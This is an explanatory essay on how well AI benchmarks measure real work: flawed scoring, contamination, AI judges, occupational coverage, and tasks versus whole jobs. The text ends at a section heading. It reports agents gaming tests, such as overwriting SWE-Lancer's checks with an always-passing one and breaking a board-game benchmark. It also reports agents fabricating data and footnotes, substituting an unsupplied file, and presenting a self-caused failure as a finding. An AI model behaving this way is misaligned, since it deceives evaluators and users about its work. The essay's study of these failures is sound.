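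Bean and colleagues' review mostly measures how well researchers justified their benchmarks, and a test can be sound even if its makers never explained why. The experts' answers also involved a good deal of judgement. When two of them reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review stops in 2024 and omits tests that companies released without going through a conference, so it offers little evidence about the work benchmarks of the past two years.

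Benchmarks for agents can be faulty in new ways, because the tester has to build a working environment and decide whether the agent left it in the right state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular agent benchmarks. In seven, an agent could succeed without the ability being tested or fail despite having it. In seven, the scoring could count a failure as a success, or the reverse. All ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

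The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline customers ask for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the booking database unchanged, so the benchmark counts an unchanged database as a success on these tasks. An agent that returns an empty reply to every request therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on GPT-4o.

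Other faults lowered scores. OSWorld tests whether agents can operate a computer, and 13 of its 46 web-browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. This reduced a leading open-source agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points.

Testers can repair such faults once someone finds them. CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity test, gave credit for one type of database attack whenever the command "SLEEP" appeared in a log, even if the command had not run. Zhu and colleagues found that correcting this and another flaw reduced overestimation by 33 points.

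In October 2026 Epoch AI launched a series of benchmark reviews (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Later that month Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a new batch of eight. One benchmark was graded "Verified", three were graded "Flawed", and four had too little public information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common faults are, but it is a poor result that outsiders couldn't check half of them.

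### What pushes scores up

Contamination occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall answers it could not have worked out. Bean and colleagues think this has probably inflated scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, because models did significantly worse on new questions of the same kind. They still consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but they have doubts about treating it as a test of logical reasoning.

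Keeping a benchmark's questions private, as is done with most of RLI's projects, prevents direct leaks, but developers can still train for the test by creating or buying practice tasks that closely resemble it. Burnham suggests that scores rising together on two very different hidden benchmarks might be a sign of general ability. But it would be hard to rule out that someone at the lab had bought practice tasks resembling one of them. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers know much better how to raise scores than how to create meaningful tests.

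A model that has trained on thousands of spreadsheet problems may really be better at spreadsheets. Its score is too high only to the extent that the improvement doesn't carry over to the work the test represents.

Testing a model on new material can help show whether its score depends only on what it has read. Epoch AI has agents play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy video game that is nearly ten years old and much discussed online. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games at the hardest setting, and 35% at the hardest setting of the sequel, which came out this year. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But top human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel, so Astra came closer to them in the sequel, even though it knew less about that game. Astra's skill evidently doesn't come only from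 what it had read about the original.

Agents can also exploit faults in the scoring. SWE-Lancer, a test of freelance programming, kept its checks in a password-protected archive whose contents an agent could overwrite without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the checks with a check that always passes and score 100% without doing any work. Newer models may be better at finding such faults. Stewart reports that GPT-6 Astra found a creative way to break Epoch AI's own board-game benchmark.

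### What pushes scores down

Elicitation is the effort testers make to get a model's best performance, and too little of it produces scores that are too low. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* considers the scaffold the most important choice. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, changing only the scaffold changed the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

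The Center for AI Safety found the critic agent in its revised RLI set-up especially useful, because agents tend to overrate their own work and rarely criticize it. A client who ran the model without a critic would get worse results than the benchmark suggests, though a client with a better scaffold might get better results.

Time and budget limits also affect scores. Adamczewski has been developing MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and observed behaviour, without seeing the source code. In early experiments, the best systems had not finished the largest programs, of roughly 100,000 lines, after using up to a billion tokens. Adamczewski's best guess was that they would succeed with a larger budget, in which case the failures reflect the budget as much as the systems' ability.

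Refusals also lower scores. A model that declines to answer dangerous biology questions will do badly on a biology test, even if it knows the answers. Its low score is a fair measure of what ordinary users will get from the product, but it understates what someone could do after getting past the safeguards.

The choice of scaffold likewise depends on the claim being made. A common scaffold is usually enough for comparing models, but a claim about the limits of current AI calls for the strongest tools available. Epoch AI warns that customizing the set-up for each model makes comparisons harder and risks tuning the set-up to the test.

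Because of these effects, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. An agent that completes a task without a shortcut can do that task under those conditions, but an agent that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or a larger budget.

### When an AI grades the work

Automated graders can make scores too low or too high. The new APEX-Agents judge lowers scores by failing some correct items. The Center for AI Safety's experiment on RLI shows how much a grader can inflate them.

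Human evaluation for RLI is slow and expensive, so the Center built an AI judge to see whether it could replace the human evaluators. The judge, an agent running on a leading model, opened the AI's deliverable and the professional's in real applications, inspected them as a client would, and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. The Center tuned the judge on four older models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max), setting a single threshold so that its pass rate across the four combined matched the human one. The Center then used the same judge and threshold on two newer models.

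| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four older models, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The human evaluators accepted GPT-5.5's work on 15 of 240 projects, while the judge accepted it on 43. The Center chose the threshold to make the judge closely match the evaluators on the older models, so that match isn't evidence that the judge was ever accurate.

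The Center explains that judging this work takes many of the skills needed to do it. In one project, the client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured. To catch the substitution, a judge has to open the 3D file and examine the geometry, and current agents are weak at using that kind of software. Newer models may also produce more work that looks right at first glance, which would explain why the judge's error grew.

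The judge was much better at ranking the models. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with the human ranking, where 1 would be a perfect match. Someone choosing between an old model and a new one could reasonably have relied on it, but would have been wrong to conclude that GPT-5.5 could complete 18% of the projects. Applying the same correction to every model would not have fixed the figures, because the judge's rate was 2.9 times too high for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 times too high for Opus 4.8, and the error for the next model is unknown.

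The Center considers the judge useful for tracking relative progress. It is useful for ranking the models, but not for measuring how much they improved. GPT-5.5's acceptance rate was just under double that of the older models in the human evaluators' ratings, but about six times as high in the judge's.

AI graders may do better when all the evidence is in a form they can read. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI systems that look for errors in policy research papers. The first reasoning models caught around 30% of the errors. About 18 months later, in July 2026, one system caught 99%. This figure covers only errors caught, and a grader also has to avoid failing correct work. Still, progress is so fast that the RLI result may not hold for the next generation of judges. Testers will need to compare each new judge with people again, using work from the newest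 models.

### Rankings and levels

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* describes an older case of the same contrast between rankings and levels. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet. Accuracy on them was 11 to 14 percentage points lower, but the order of the models barely changed.

A fault in a benchmark can change how models rank unless it affects them all about equally. On SWE-bench Verified, incomplete checks let some incorrect code pass, and Zhu and colleagues report that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong as a result. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that faulty questions can promote weaker models and penalize better ones. Rankings are least reliable when models have similar scores. The RLI judge put Opus 4.8 ahead of GPT-5.5 by only two projects out of 240, compared with five for the human evaluators.

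### When many imperfect tests agree

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that nobody has to rely on a single test. If one model outscores another on many imperfect mathematics tests, it is probably better at mathematics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets two conditions for this argument. Different tests of mathematics should give similar results, and the pattern should be distinguishable from the results of tests of other abilities.

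The argument also depends on where the errors come from. A simple model of a test score is:

score = ability + error shared by all the tests + error specific to this test

Averaging many tests reduces the specific errors, because some are too high and others too low. It does nothing to the shared error. If s is the typical size of the shared error and e the typical size of the specific errors, the average of n tests has a typical error of

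√(s² + e²/n)

Suppose a single test is typically off by 10 points. If the tests share none of that error, averaging 16 of them reduces it to 2.5 points. If the error shared by all the tests is 6 points and the error specific to each test is 8, a single test is still typically off by 10, but averaging 16 tests reduces the error only to about 6.3, and averaging a thousand would still leave it at about 6.

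The reply therefore works best when the tests have different makers, questions and grading methods, and is weaker when they share a source of error. In Bean and colleagues' review, 42.6% of benchmarks reused material from earlier ones, so a leaked question could inflate several scores at once. Tests that use the same AI judge will share its errors. Developers who train on every popular type of test could raise all the scores together, while their models improve less at work that looks different.

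GDPval, RLI and APEX-Agents have different makers, tasks and grading, so the rise in scores on all three is good evidence that models have become better at digital work. But in all three the agent gets a single prompt and can't ask anyone questions, so the rise is no evidence that agents could find out what a client wants.

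## Which parts of working life the tests cover

Even a sound test of spreadsheet work provides little evidence about nursing or running a warehouse. Coverage is the share of real occupations, tasks or skills that a set of benchmarks tests. To measure it, researchers need a list of the work people do and a way to match test tasks to it. In the United States, the list usually comes from O*NET. Its entry for lawyers, for example, lists 22 tasks, including drafting legal documents, advising clients on business deals and supervising legal assistants.

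### Matching test tasks to jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks. Many of the tasks were near-repeats, so the researchers worked with a sample of 10,288. They gave GPT-5 the instructions for each task and asked it to pick every entry that applied from two lists based on O*NET. One list has 23 job families, such as management or law, and the other has 41 activities found in many jobs, such as getting information or guiding subordinates.

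The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding* reproduces an example task in which an agent must check that a company's transactions are in the right expense categories. The task matched both the business and finance family and the office support family. It also matched activities of all four broad types on the second list: taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others and producing output.

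Human reviewers checked the matches for 90 tasks and agreed with GPT-5 about 91% of the time on job families and 89% on activities. Most disagreements involved vague instructions, such as "Build a music recommendation system", which could belong to media or computing. The reviewers were judging matches GPT-5 had already made, so they may have approved plausible matches they wouldn't have chosen themselves. An error rate of around 10% hardly matters for a job family with thousands of matches, but it could distort the figures for the smallest families.

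### Heavy on software, light on management

The table compares four job families. The digital and benchmark shares come from Wang and colleagues' study and The Decoder's account of it. The employment shares come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026).

| Job family | Share of tasks that are digital | Share of benchmark matches | Share of US employment |
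|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | – | 45% | 3.4% |
| Management | 88% | 1.4% | 7.2% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The 45% is 8,622 of 19,179 matches. There are more matches than tasks in the sample, presumably because a task that fits several families counts once for each.

Wang and colleagues put computing and mathematics at 7.6% of US employment, more than twice the official figure. According to The Decoder, their data show 5.2 million workers in the field. That is 7.6% of only 68 million workers, while the official percentages imply a workforce of about 150 million, so the 7.6% may be a share of a smaller total, such as digital work alone. By either figure, computing's share of the benchmarks is many times its share of employment.

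The digital shares come from another language model, Anthropic's Claude, which labelled each O*NET task as either digital or physical. A manager's talk with an unhappy employee is neither, but it had to get one of those labels. Management's 88% digital share may therefore include a lot of work that people do by talking to each other.

The tests are similarly uneven across activities. The benchmarks cover 35 of the 41 activities (85%), but an activity counts as covered if a single test task matches it. Getting information and working with computers take up a disproportionate share of the tests, though they account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each job. The Decoder notes that some activities, such as guiding and motivating subordinates, have no test tasks.

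### Mercor's map

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, a second survey of coverage published in October 2026, uses 29 benchmarks and a stricter rule: an O*NET task is covered only if a language model matches it to at least five test prompts. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 5%. They cover at least one task in 208 of 923 occupations, or 23%. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of the 89 healthcare practitioner occupations and 9 of the 62 in education and libraries.

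Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Counting hours can give a very different result from counting tasks. For example, language models could help with 44% of the tasks listed for massage therapists, such as keeping treatment records, but those tasks take up only about 16% of the therapists' time (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating time spent on work tasks*).

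O*NET doesn't record how long tasks take, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to estimate it. They started with O*NET's surveys of how often workers do each task. They then showed a language model pairs of tasks and asked which one takes longer to do once. Finally, they solved for durations that fit those rankings and add up to a normal working day:

share of time on a task = (times per day × hours each time) ÷ hours in the working day

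Mercor combined these time shares with its own matches. The 90% figure depends on one language model's classification of what each prompt tests and another's comparison of how long tasks take, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

Mercor sells tests and training data, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps. Experts on its platform earn over $4 million a day in total, according to Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*. The map includes Mercor's own APEX benchmarks, and the company hopes to help fill the gaps it finds. But Mercor publishes reasons to think its coverage figures are too low. The list of 29 benchmarks is incomplete, Mercor capped the number in each job family, and it left out saturated benchmarks, which tend to contain the work that is easiest for AI.

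### Why one study finds 57% and the other 5%

Wang and colleagues report that existing benchmarks cover 56.5% of work domains, while Mercor's figure is 5% of tasks. The figures differ mostly because the studies count different things. Wang and colleagues count 13 of 23 job families as covered because at least one test task matches each of them. Mercor's figure is a share of individual O*NET tasks, each of which needs five prompts to count as covered.

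Mercor's coverage is higher than the other study's when counted by job family, with at least one covered occupation in 16 of its 22 families (73%). Its 29 benchmarks reached a larger share of families than the other study's 43, probably because Mercor deliberately spread its selection across the economy. The two studies broadly agree on how much of the economy AI tests have reached, since current benchmarks cover most broad fields but test very little of what people do in them.

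AI can score well on questions about an occupation even when those questions test few of its work activities. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports results by occupation and the number of relevant work activities tested. For economists, the average score was 0.88 on 114 questions, but these tested only 2 of 10 activities. For public relations specialists, the questions tested 1 of 7.

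In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) object to labelling benchmarks "legal" or "healthcare", because readers take the score as evidence about the whole field. They prefer to name the activity tested, and they derive 18 activities from O*NET, including investigation, inspection and advising. Even a benchmark that matches one of these activities may cover only part of it. A document retrieval test may count towards investigation, but an investigator also has to decide which documents matter and reconstruct what happened.

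### Why the gaps are where they are

Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern largely to "methodological convenience". Benchmark makers favour work that is digital, easy to describe in writing and easy to grade, such as fixing software bugs. SWE-bench, the predecessor of SWE-bench Verified, uses real problem reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. The report serves as the instructions, the existing code is the material to work on, and automatic checks grade the result. Hua and colleagues point out that such tasks leave out other parts of a software engineer's work, such as clarifying what users need, reviewing colleagues' code and planning a release.

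Management is hard to test because its goals are often ambiguous and it may take months to find out whether a decision was a good one. GDPval and RLI exclude some work for similar reasons. Physical work is even harder to include. Wang and colleagues added two benchmarks of physical tasks, but found that many robotics tests are difficult to match to an occupation because they consist of basic movements, such as grasping, or specify the goal with a picture.

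Money, as well as convenience, seems to influence which tasks benchmarks cover. Mercor found that benchmarks were more likely to cover tasks from occupations with larger total wage bills. Benchmarks test many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of those done by legal secretaries or court clerks, although AI could help with those too. However, Mercor selected its benchmarks partly for economic relevance, which may explain some of this pattern.

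One can reasonably defend the emphasis on software, because programming is useful in many other fields and an agent that writes good code may speed up work there. People also use agents most for programming. The Decoder cites an Anthropic analysis in which software development made up nearly half of the actions agents took through the company's developer interface. But usage is a poor basis for choosing what to test, because people mostly use agents for work the agents already do well. Developers also train their models to improve on popular benchmarks, so agents may fall further behind in the fields that benchmarks don't cover.

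### How the mix of tasks changes the score

An invented example shows how much the choice of tasks can matter. A model succeeds on 80% of software tasks and 20% of all others. On a benchmark in which 70% of the tasks are software, its score is

0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 20% = 62%

If software instead gets the 7.6% weight that Wang and colleagues give to computing and mathematics, the score is

0.076 × 80% + 0.924 × 20% ≈ 25%

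With the official 3.4%, the score would be about 22%. The same model gets all three scores, and each is correct for its mix of tasks. Reading the 62% as the share of the country's work that the model can do would overstate that share by a factor of more than two.

Reweighting can also reverse a ranking. A second model that succeeds on 60% of software tasks and 40% of other tasks would score 54% on the benchmark, 8 points behind the first. If software tasks were instead weighted at 7.6%, in line with employment, the second model would score about 42% and be well ahead. If the first model improved from 80% to 90% on software tasks alone, its benchmark score would rise by 7 points, but its employment-weighted score would rise by less than one.

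These calculations need a success rate for the work the benchmarks don't cover, which is usually missing. If benchmarks cover 10% of working hours, as Mercor estimates, and a model succeeds on 80% of the covered work, its success rate across all work could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Common sense narrows the range, since a language model on its own can't fit a pipe or lift a patient. It helps much less with untested office work, where the model might do worse than on software, or better if the work is routine.

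### The case for testing only some fields

In *GDPx*, published in November, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI and computer chips, argue that it would be a mistake to remedy gaps in coverage with a benchmark that samples sectors in proportion to their size. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models quickly repay their cost. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) adds that a model as expensive as Claude Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Testing the strongest models on such tasks would reveal little about where they will have an effect.

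Their benchmark, GDPx, therefore has 206 tasks from 11 fields, which 14 specialist data companies helped to build:

- chip design, hardware design and materials science
- software engineering, cybersecurity and biology
- finance, law and quantitative trading
- AI alignment and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI research that AI carries out

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Claude Opus 5.5 led the early November leaderboard on the *GDPx* website with 12.0%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9%. GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead by the end of the month.

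The argument is strongest for fields whose influence has little to do with how many people work in them. If AI speeds up AI research, better models will reach every other occupation sooner, even though AI researchers are a tiny part of the workforce. A cyberattack can do damage far out of proportion to the number of people who work in cybersecurity. A benchmark weighted by employment would give both fields almost no weight.

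The choice of fields is itself a forecast, and GDPx can't test it. If AI changed insurance offices first, the scores wouldn't show it. The makers also wanted tasks that the best models usually fail, so the 12% score doesn't mean that AI can do 12% of the work in these fields. Safety filters also lowered some scores by blocking certain requests in biology, cybersecurity and alignment. Fields average fewer than 20 tasks each, so one task can move a field's score by about 5 points.

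GDPx is suited to measuring which model is best at difficult work that buyers will pay a lot for, and how quickly the best models are improving at it. To estimate the share of today's work that AI could do, a forecaster needs a cross-section of work weighted by hours, or by wages if the question is about pay. The two approaches can give very different results in law. Kan and colleagues report that their legal tasks are so hard that nearly every model scores zero. The same models might already be able to do much of a legal secretary's work.

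## Why doing tasks differs from doing a job

Even if benchmarks covered all 22 tasks that O*NET lists for lawyers, a model that passed every one might still be unable to do a lawyer's job. A task, such as drafting a contract, has a recognizable end, while a job is a continuing responsibility for a changing set of tasks, including deciding what to do next and noticing work that nobody has listed. An organisation's workflow is the route work takes through several people and computer systems before a customer gets the result.

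In the accounting benchmark's fictional law firm, checking December's client advances against the general accounts is a task. The accountant's job would include doing this every month, asking a lawyer about an odd invoice, and remembering that the client disputed a bill last spring. The firm's workflow for closing its books would also involve the lawyers who submit expenses and the manager who approves the accounts. An agent that checks the advances in five minutes won't help the firm close its books any sooner if the firm has to wait a week for a lawyer's receipts.

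People who are impressed by current models also distinguish doing tasks from doing a job. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, defined as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. Mollick adds that this definition leaves out most jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many.

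### What an isolated task leaves out

A benchmark task usually begins after someone has decided what is needed. At work, a client's goals often become clear only through a long exchange, as Brand and Burnham point out, so an agent that produces exactly what the client asked for in the first email may produce the wrong thing.

Employees also use tacit knowledge, which they haven't written down. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a programming benchmark built on private code licensed from real companies, each with its own rules and ways of writing software. Eight combinations of model and scaffold made 640 attempts at ten tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 running in Claude Code, succeeded in 38.8% of its 80 attempts. The score doesn't separate failures caused by unfamiliar company rules from those caused by hard programming problems, and ten tasks are a small sample.

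An informal experiment from February 2026 makes coordination and responsibility easier to see. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three pieces of work to AI systems: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article, and publishing a finished article online. The systems failed at all three.

For the newsletter article, Ho gave Claude Opus 4.5 two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, much as colleagues would. The model added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and Ho would rather have rewritten the piece from scratch. A benchmark that graded only the first draft would not have tested whether the model could work with a reviewer.

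In the publishing test, ChatGPT's browser agent copied the main text correctly but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers, but Ho was able to step in before anything was sent. On a benchmark, this would be one failed task, the same as stopping halfway. If the article had gone out, an employer would have had to correct it, apologize to readers and decide whether the agent could keep its access. Because such errors are possible, someone also has to check the work that turns out to be fine.

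### How much faster a whole job becomes

Suppose AI does 60% of a job's hours five times faster, while the other 40% takes as long as before. Taking the original time as 1, the new time is

0.40 + 0.60 ÷ 5 = 0.52

The worker can now produce 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9 times as much, far less than five times. Even if the AI's part took no time, output would be only 2.5 times the original. If checking the AI's work took a tenth of the original hours, the five-fold speed-up would raise output to about 1.6 times the original.

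The calculation assumes that the job always needs both kinds of work in the same proportions. A consultant who has to interview a client before each report can't write five times as many reports just because the writing is faster. But a translator with a backlog of simple documents could take on more of the work that AI speeds up, and so would gain more than calculated.

The work that AI doesn't speed up also takes a larger share of the worker's time, rising from 40% to 77% in the example. Ho expects something similar at Epoch AI, where staff prepare questions before recording a podcast. If a model wrote better questions, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the conversation. Ho argues that such bottlenecks can shift surprisingly far, and that people who treat a job as one activity and predict when AI will master it will usually expect automation too soon. Ho still expects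 the last bottlenecks to disappear eventually.

### Errors that add up, and agents that repair them

Errors also compound over long projects. If a project takes 20 steps, each step has a 95% chance of success, and any error ruins the result, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%. An agent could therefore score 95% on a test of single steps and still fail most 20-step projects.

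People make mistakes too, and fix them. An agent can do the same by testing its code or rereading its report. The table shows how much fixing mistakes would change the result, assuming that errors are independent and repairs are complete.

| Share of errors the agent repairs | Effective success per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 36% |
| Half | 97.5% | 60% |
| Nine in ten | 99.5% | 90% |

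A gain of 4.5 points on single steps would therefore take the agent from failing most projects to completing nearly all of them. Someone who followed only the single-step scores could easily underestimate how quickly agents were becoming useful for long projects.

Some evidence suggests that errors don't simply accumulate over a long task. On RLI, models did no worse on longer projects than on shorter ones. The strategy game *Slay the Spire* requires an agent to make a long series of decisions without help. Six months earlier the best models could barely beat it, but Mantell and Stewart report that they now win more than nine games in ten at the basic difficulty, and that GPT-6 Astra wins 98%. Such high win rates would be unlikely if every mistake lost the game.

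An agent can't fix an error it hasn't noticed. A game quickly shows the player what each move has done, but an error in a spreadsheet may stay hidden until somebody relies on the wrong number.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI turned Ho's experiment into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. For the October 2026 round, the researchers chose 11 tasks from five areas of the organisation's work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Six models received roughly the context a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account. Each model attempted each task once, without human help.

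In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that people graded AI models' work by hand, using rubrics based on what Epoch AI expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI was content to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%. Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

Hong and colleagues note that models may collect most of their points on the easier parts of a rubric. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. A score of 65% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the work was automated, or that the models were 65% of the way to automating all of it.

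An agent that doesn't notice its own error can reach a wrong conclusion even if every later step is flawless. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 received many samples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart cluttered with information, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. According to Mantell and Stewart, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

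Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try. Staff now partly automate that step. This supports Hong and colleagues' view that the economic effect comes when AI does a task well enough that people stop redoing it. But if Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that AI can do, the average score will understate how much of its work AI has taken over.

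The November round tested newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Yet the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and on which Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). An employer who chose between them using the index would have expected them to perform about equally well.

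Two Claude models analyzed a data centre as well as a contractor, but in the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference weakens the argument that agents will fix their errors, since an agent that overrates its draft is less likely to correct it.

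All of this evidence comes from one small employer, Epoch AI, whose staff research AI. The tasks involve a lot of writing, data and charts, so they offer little evidence about sales or nursing. Its staff also set the standard, and another employer might accept a plainer chart at a fraction of the price. With as few tasks as in October and a single attempt at each, a couple of unlucky runs could explain part of a 17-point gap.

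The standard may also be stricter than it looks, because Ho usually gets plenty of comments from colleagues while writing an article, and few employees would have to satisfy the whole rubric in one attempt without help. But someone at Epoch AI had already chosen the tasks and assembled the background material. A score of 100% would have shown that a model could do those tasks, but not that it could decide which research Epoch AI should do next.

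### How people and agents do the same work

A grade for the finished product doesn't show how an agent made it. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared how people and agents worked on 16 tasks, which ranged from checking attendance data to designing a logo. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and recorded their screens, mouse clicks and keystrokes. The freelancers could use any software they liked, including AI. Four agent set-ups did the same tasks: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

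The raw recordings were hard to compare because a person averaged 981 recorded actions per task and an agent 34. An agent can write an entire file in one action. The researchers' software split each recording wherever the screen changed sharply. A language model then merged related pieces and labelled each resulting step with a goal, such as formatting a data sheet, so the researchers could match a person's steps with an agent's.

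The agents wrote programs for nearly everything, including visual design, which people mostly did by eye in graphical software. The agents' work was also worse, and some of the faults were hard to see. Agents made up data to produce a plausible result. When they couldn't read a file the user had supplied, some searched for a different one and used that.

The agents took at least 88.3% less time than the average person, making them about 8.5 times as fast, and cost 90.4% to 96.2% less. These figures cover all delivered results, whether or not a client would accept them. Even if every result had been good, using that speed in the earlier calculation would raise output only from 1.9 times to about 2.1 times, because the work in the other 40% of the hours would still take as long.

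Today's agents are far more capable than the ones in this study, so its findings on quality are out of date. The recordings of human workers may be less dated. About a quarter of the freelancers' activities involved AI tools. Freelancers were 24.3% more efficient when they fitted AI into their usual way of working, but 17.7% slower when they used it to automate the work, largely because of the extra checking and debugging. They chose how to use AI, so differences in skill or in the tasks could explain some of this contrast. Randomized trials of people working with AI give stronger evidence.

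### Redesigning the job

A firm can use an agent that can't do an existing job from start to finish by dividing the work differently. Wang, Shao and colleagues suggest giving agents the steps that are easy to program and leaving people the ones where agents fail. In the law firm, an agent could reconcile the accounts every night and send anything doubtful to an accountant, who would no longer have to do the whole reconciliation at the end of the month.

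Redesign can also make the omissions described above matter less. An office can write down its unwritten rules, store documents where agents can read them, and require a person's approval before anything goes to a client. Ho's publishing agent would have been much less alarming if it could have saved drafts but not sent them.

An agent's failure to do a whole job doesn't show that the job is safe, because a firm could redesign the process around what the agent can do. That possibility gives less support to a forecast that the job will disappear, since a redesigned process still needs people to set goals, handle exceptions and answer for the result. How many people the firm needs depends on how much of that work there is and on whether customers want more of what the firm produces.

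### Testing a whole business

A tester could avoid guessing how tasks combine by testing whether an AI can run a whole business. Epoch AI gives the example of Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. Running a café produces problems that no one has turned into tasks, and an early mistake, such as ordering too much milk, has consequences the agent must deal with later. The outcome also needs little interpretation, since the measure is whether the café covers its costs.

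But the result is hard to repeat. A café can fail because of a rainy summer or a bad location, and nobody can run the same month again with a different model. Suppose half of one agent's cafés would survive their first year, compared with 70% of another's. An experimenter would need roughly 90 cafés per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Running one café can reveal kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, but not how common they are.

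Simulated companies make tests repeatable but leave out surprises that their designers didn't think of. Wang, Shao and colleagues ran their tasks in TheAgentCompany, an artificial software firm with websites for sharing files, sending messages and managing projects. Each attempt starts from the same state, and a program checks progress at several points, so testers can rerun the work with another model and see where each attempt went wrong.

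An evaluation could also measure how teams of people and agents perform. For example, an accounting firm could give agents to half of its teams, chosen at random, for several month-ends. It could compare how long each team took to get from the first request to accounts the client accepted, how many hours it spent on corrections, and how many errors surfaced later. These measures would include the waiting, questions and rework that an isolated task leaves out. The firm would need enough teams to average out differences between them, and the result would apply mainly to firms organised similarly.

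Epoch AI expects more whole-business tests, perhaps as repeated case studies instead of conventional benchmarks. Ho similarly proposes giving up some rigour for realism, and wants people in many occupations to regularly try handing their own work to AI. The repetition matters because slow tests go out of date. Developers would probably replace the models several times during a year-long trial at an accounting firm.

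## Extending score trends into the future

Because realistic tests of work are slow, forecasters tend to plot scores from quicker tests by date and extend the line. This assumes that the trend will continue and that equal gains in score always represent equal progress.

Extending the trend in GDPval scores along a straight line soon gives an impossible result. The best win-or-tie rate rose from 47.6% in September 2025 to 84.9% in April 2026, or about 5.3 percentage points a month. At that pace it would have passed 100% in July. Because the rate can't exceed 100%, its growth has to slow, and that wouldn't be evidence that AI progress had slowed.

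### Why a percentage has no natural unit of progress

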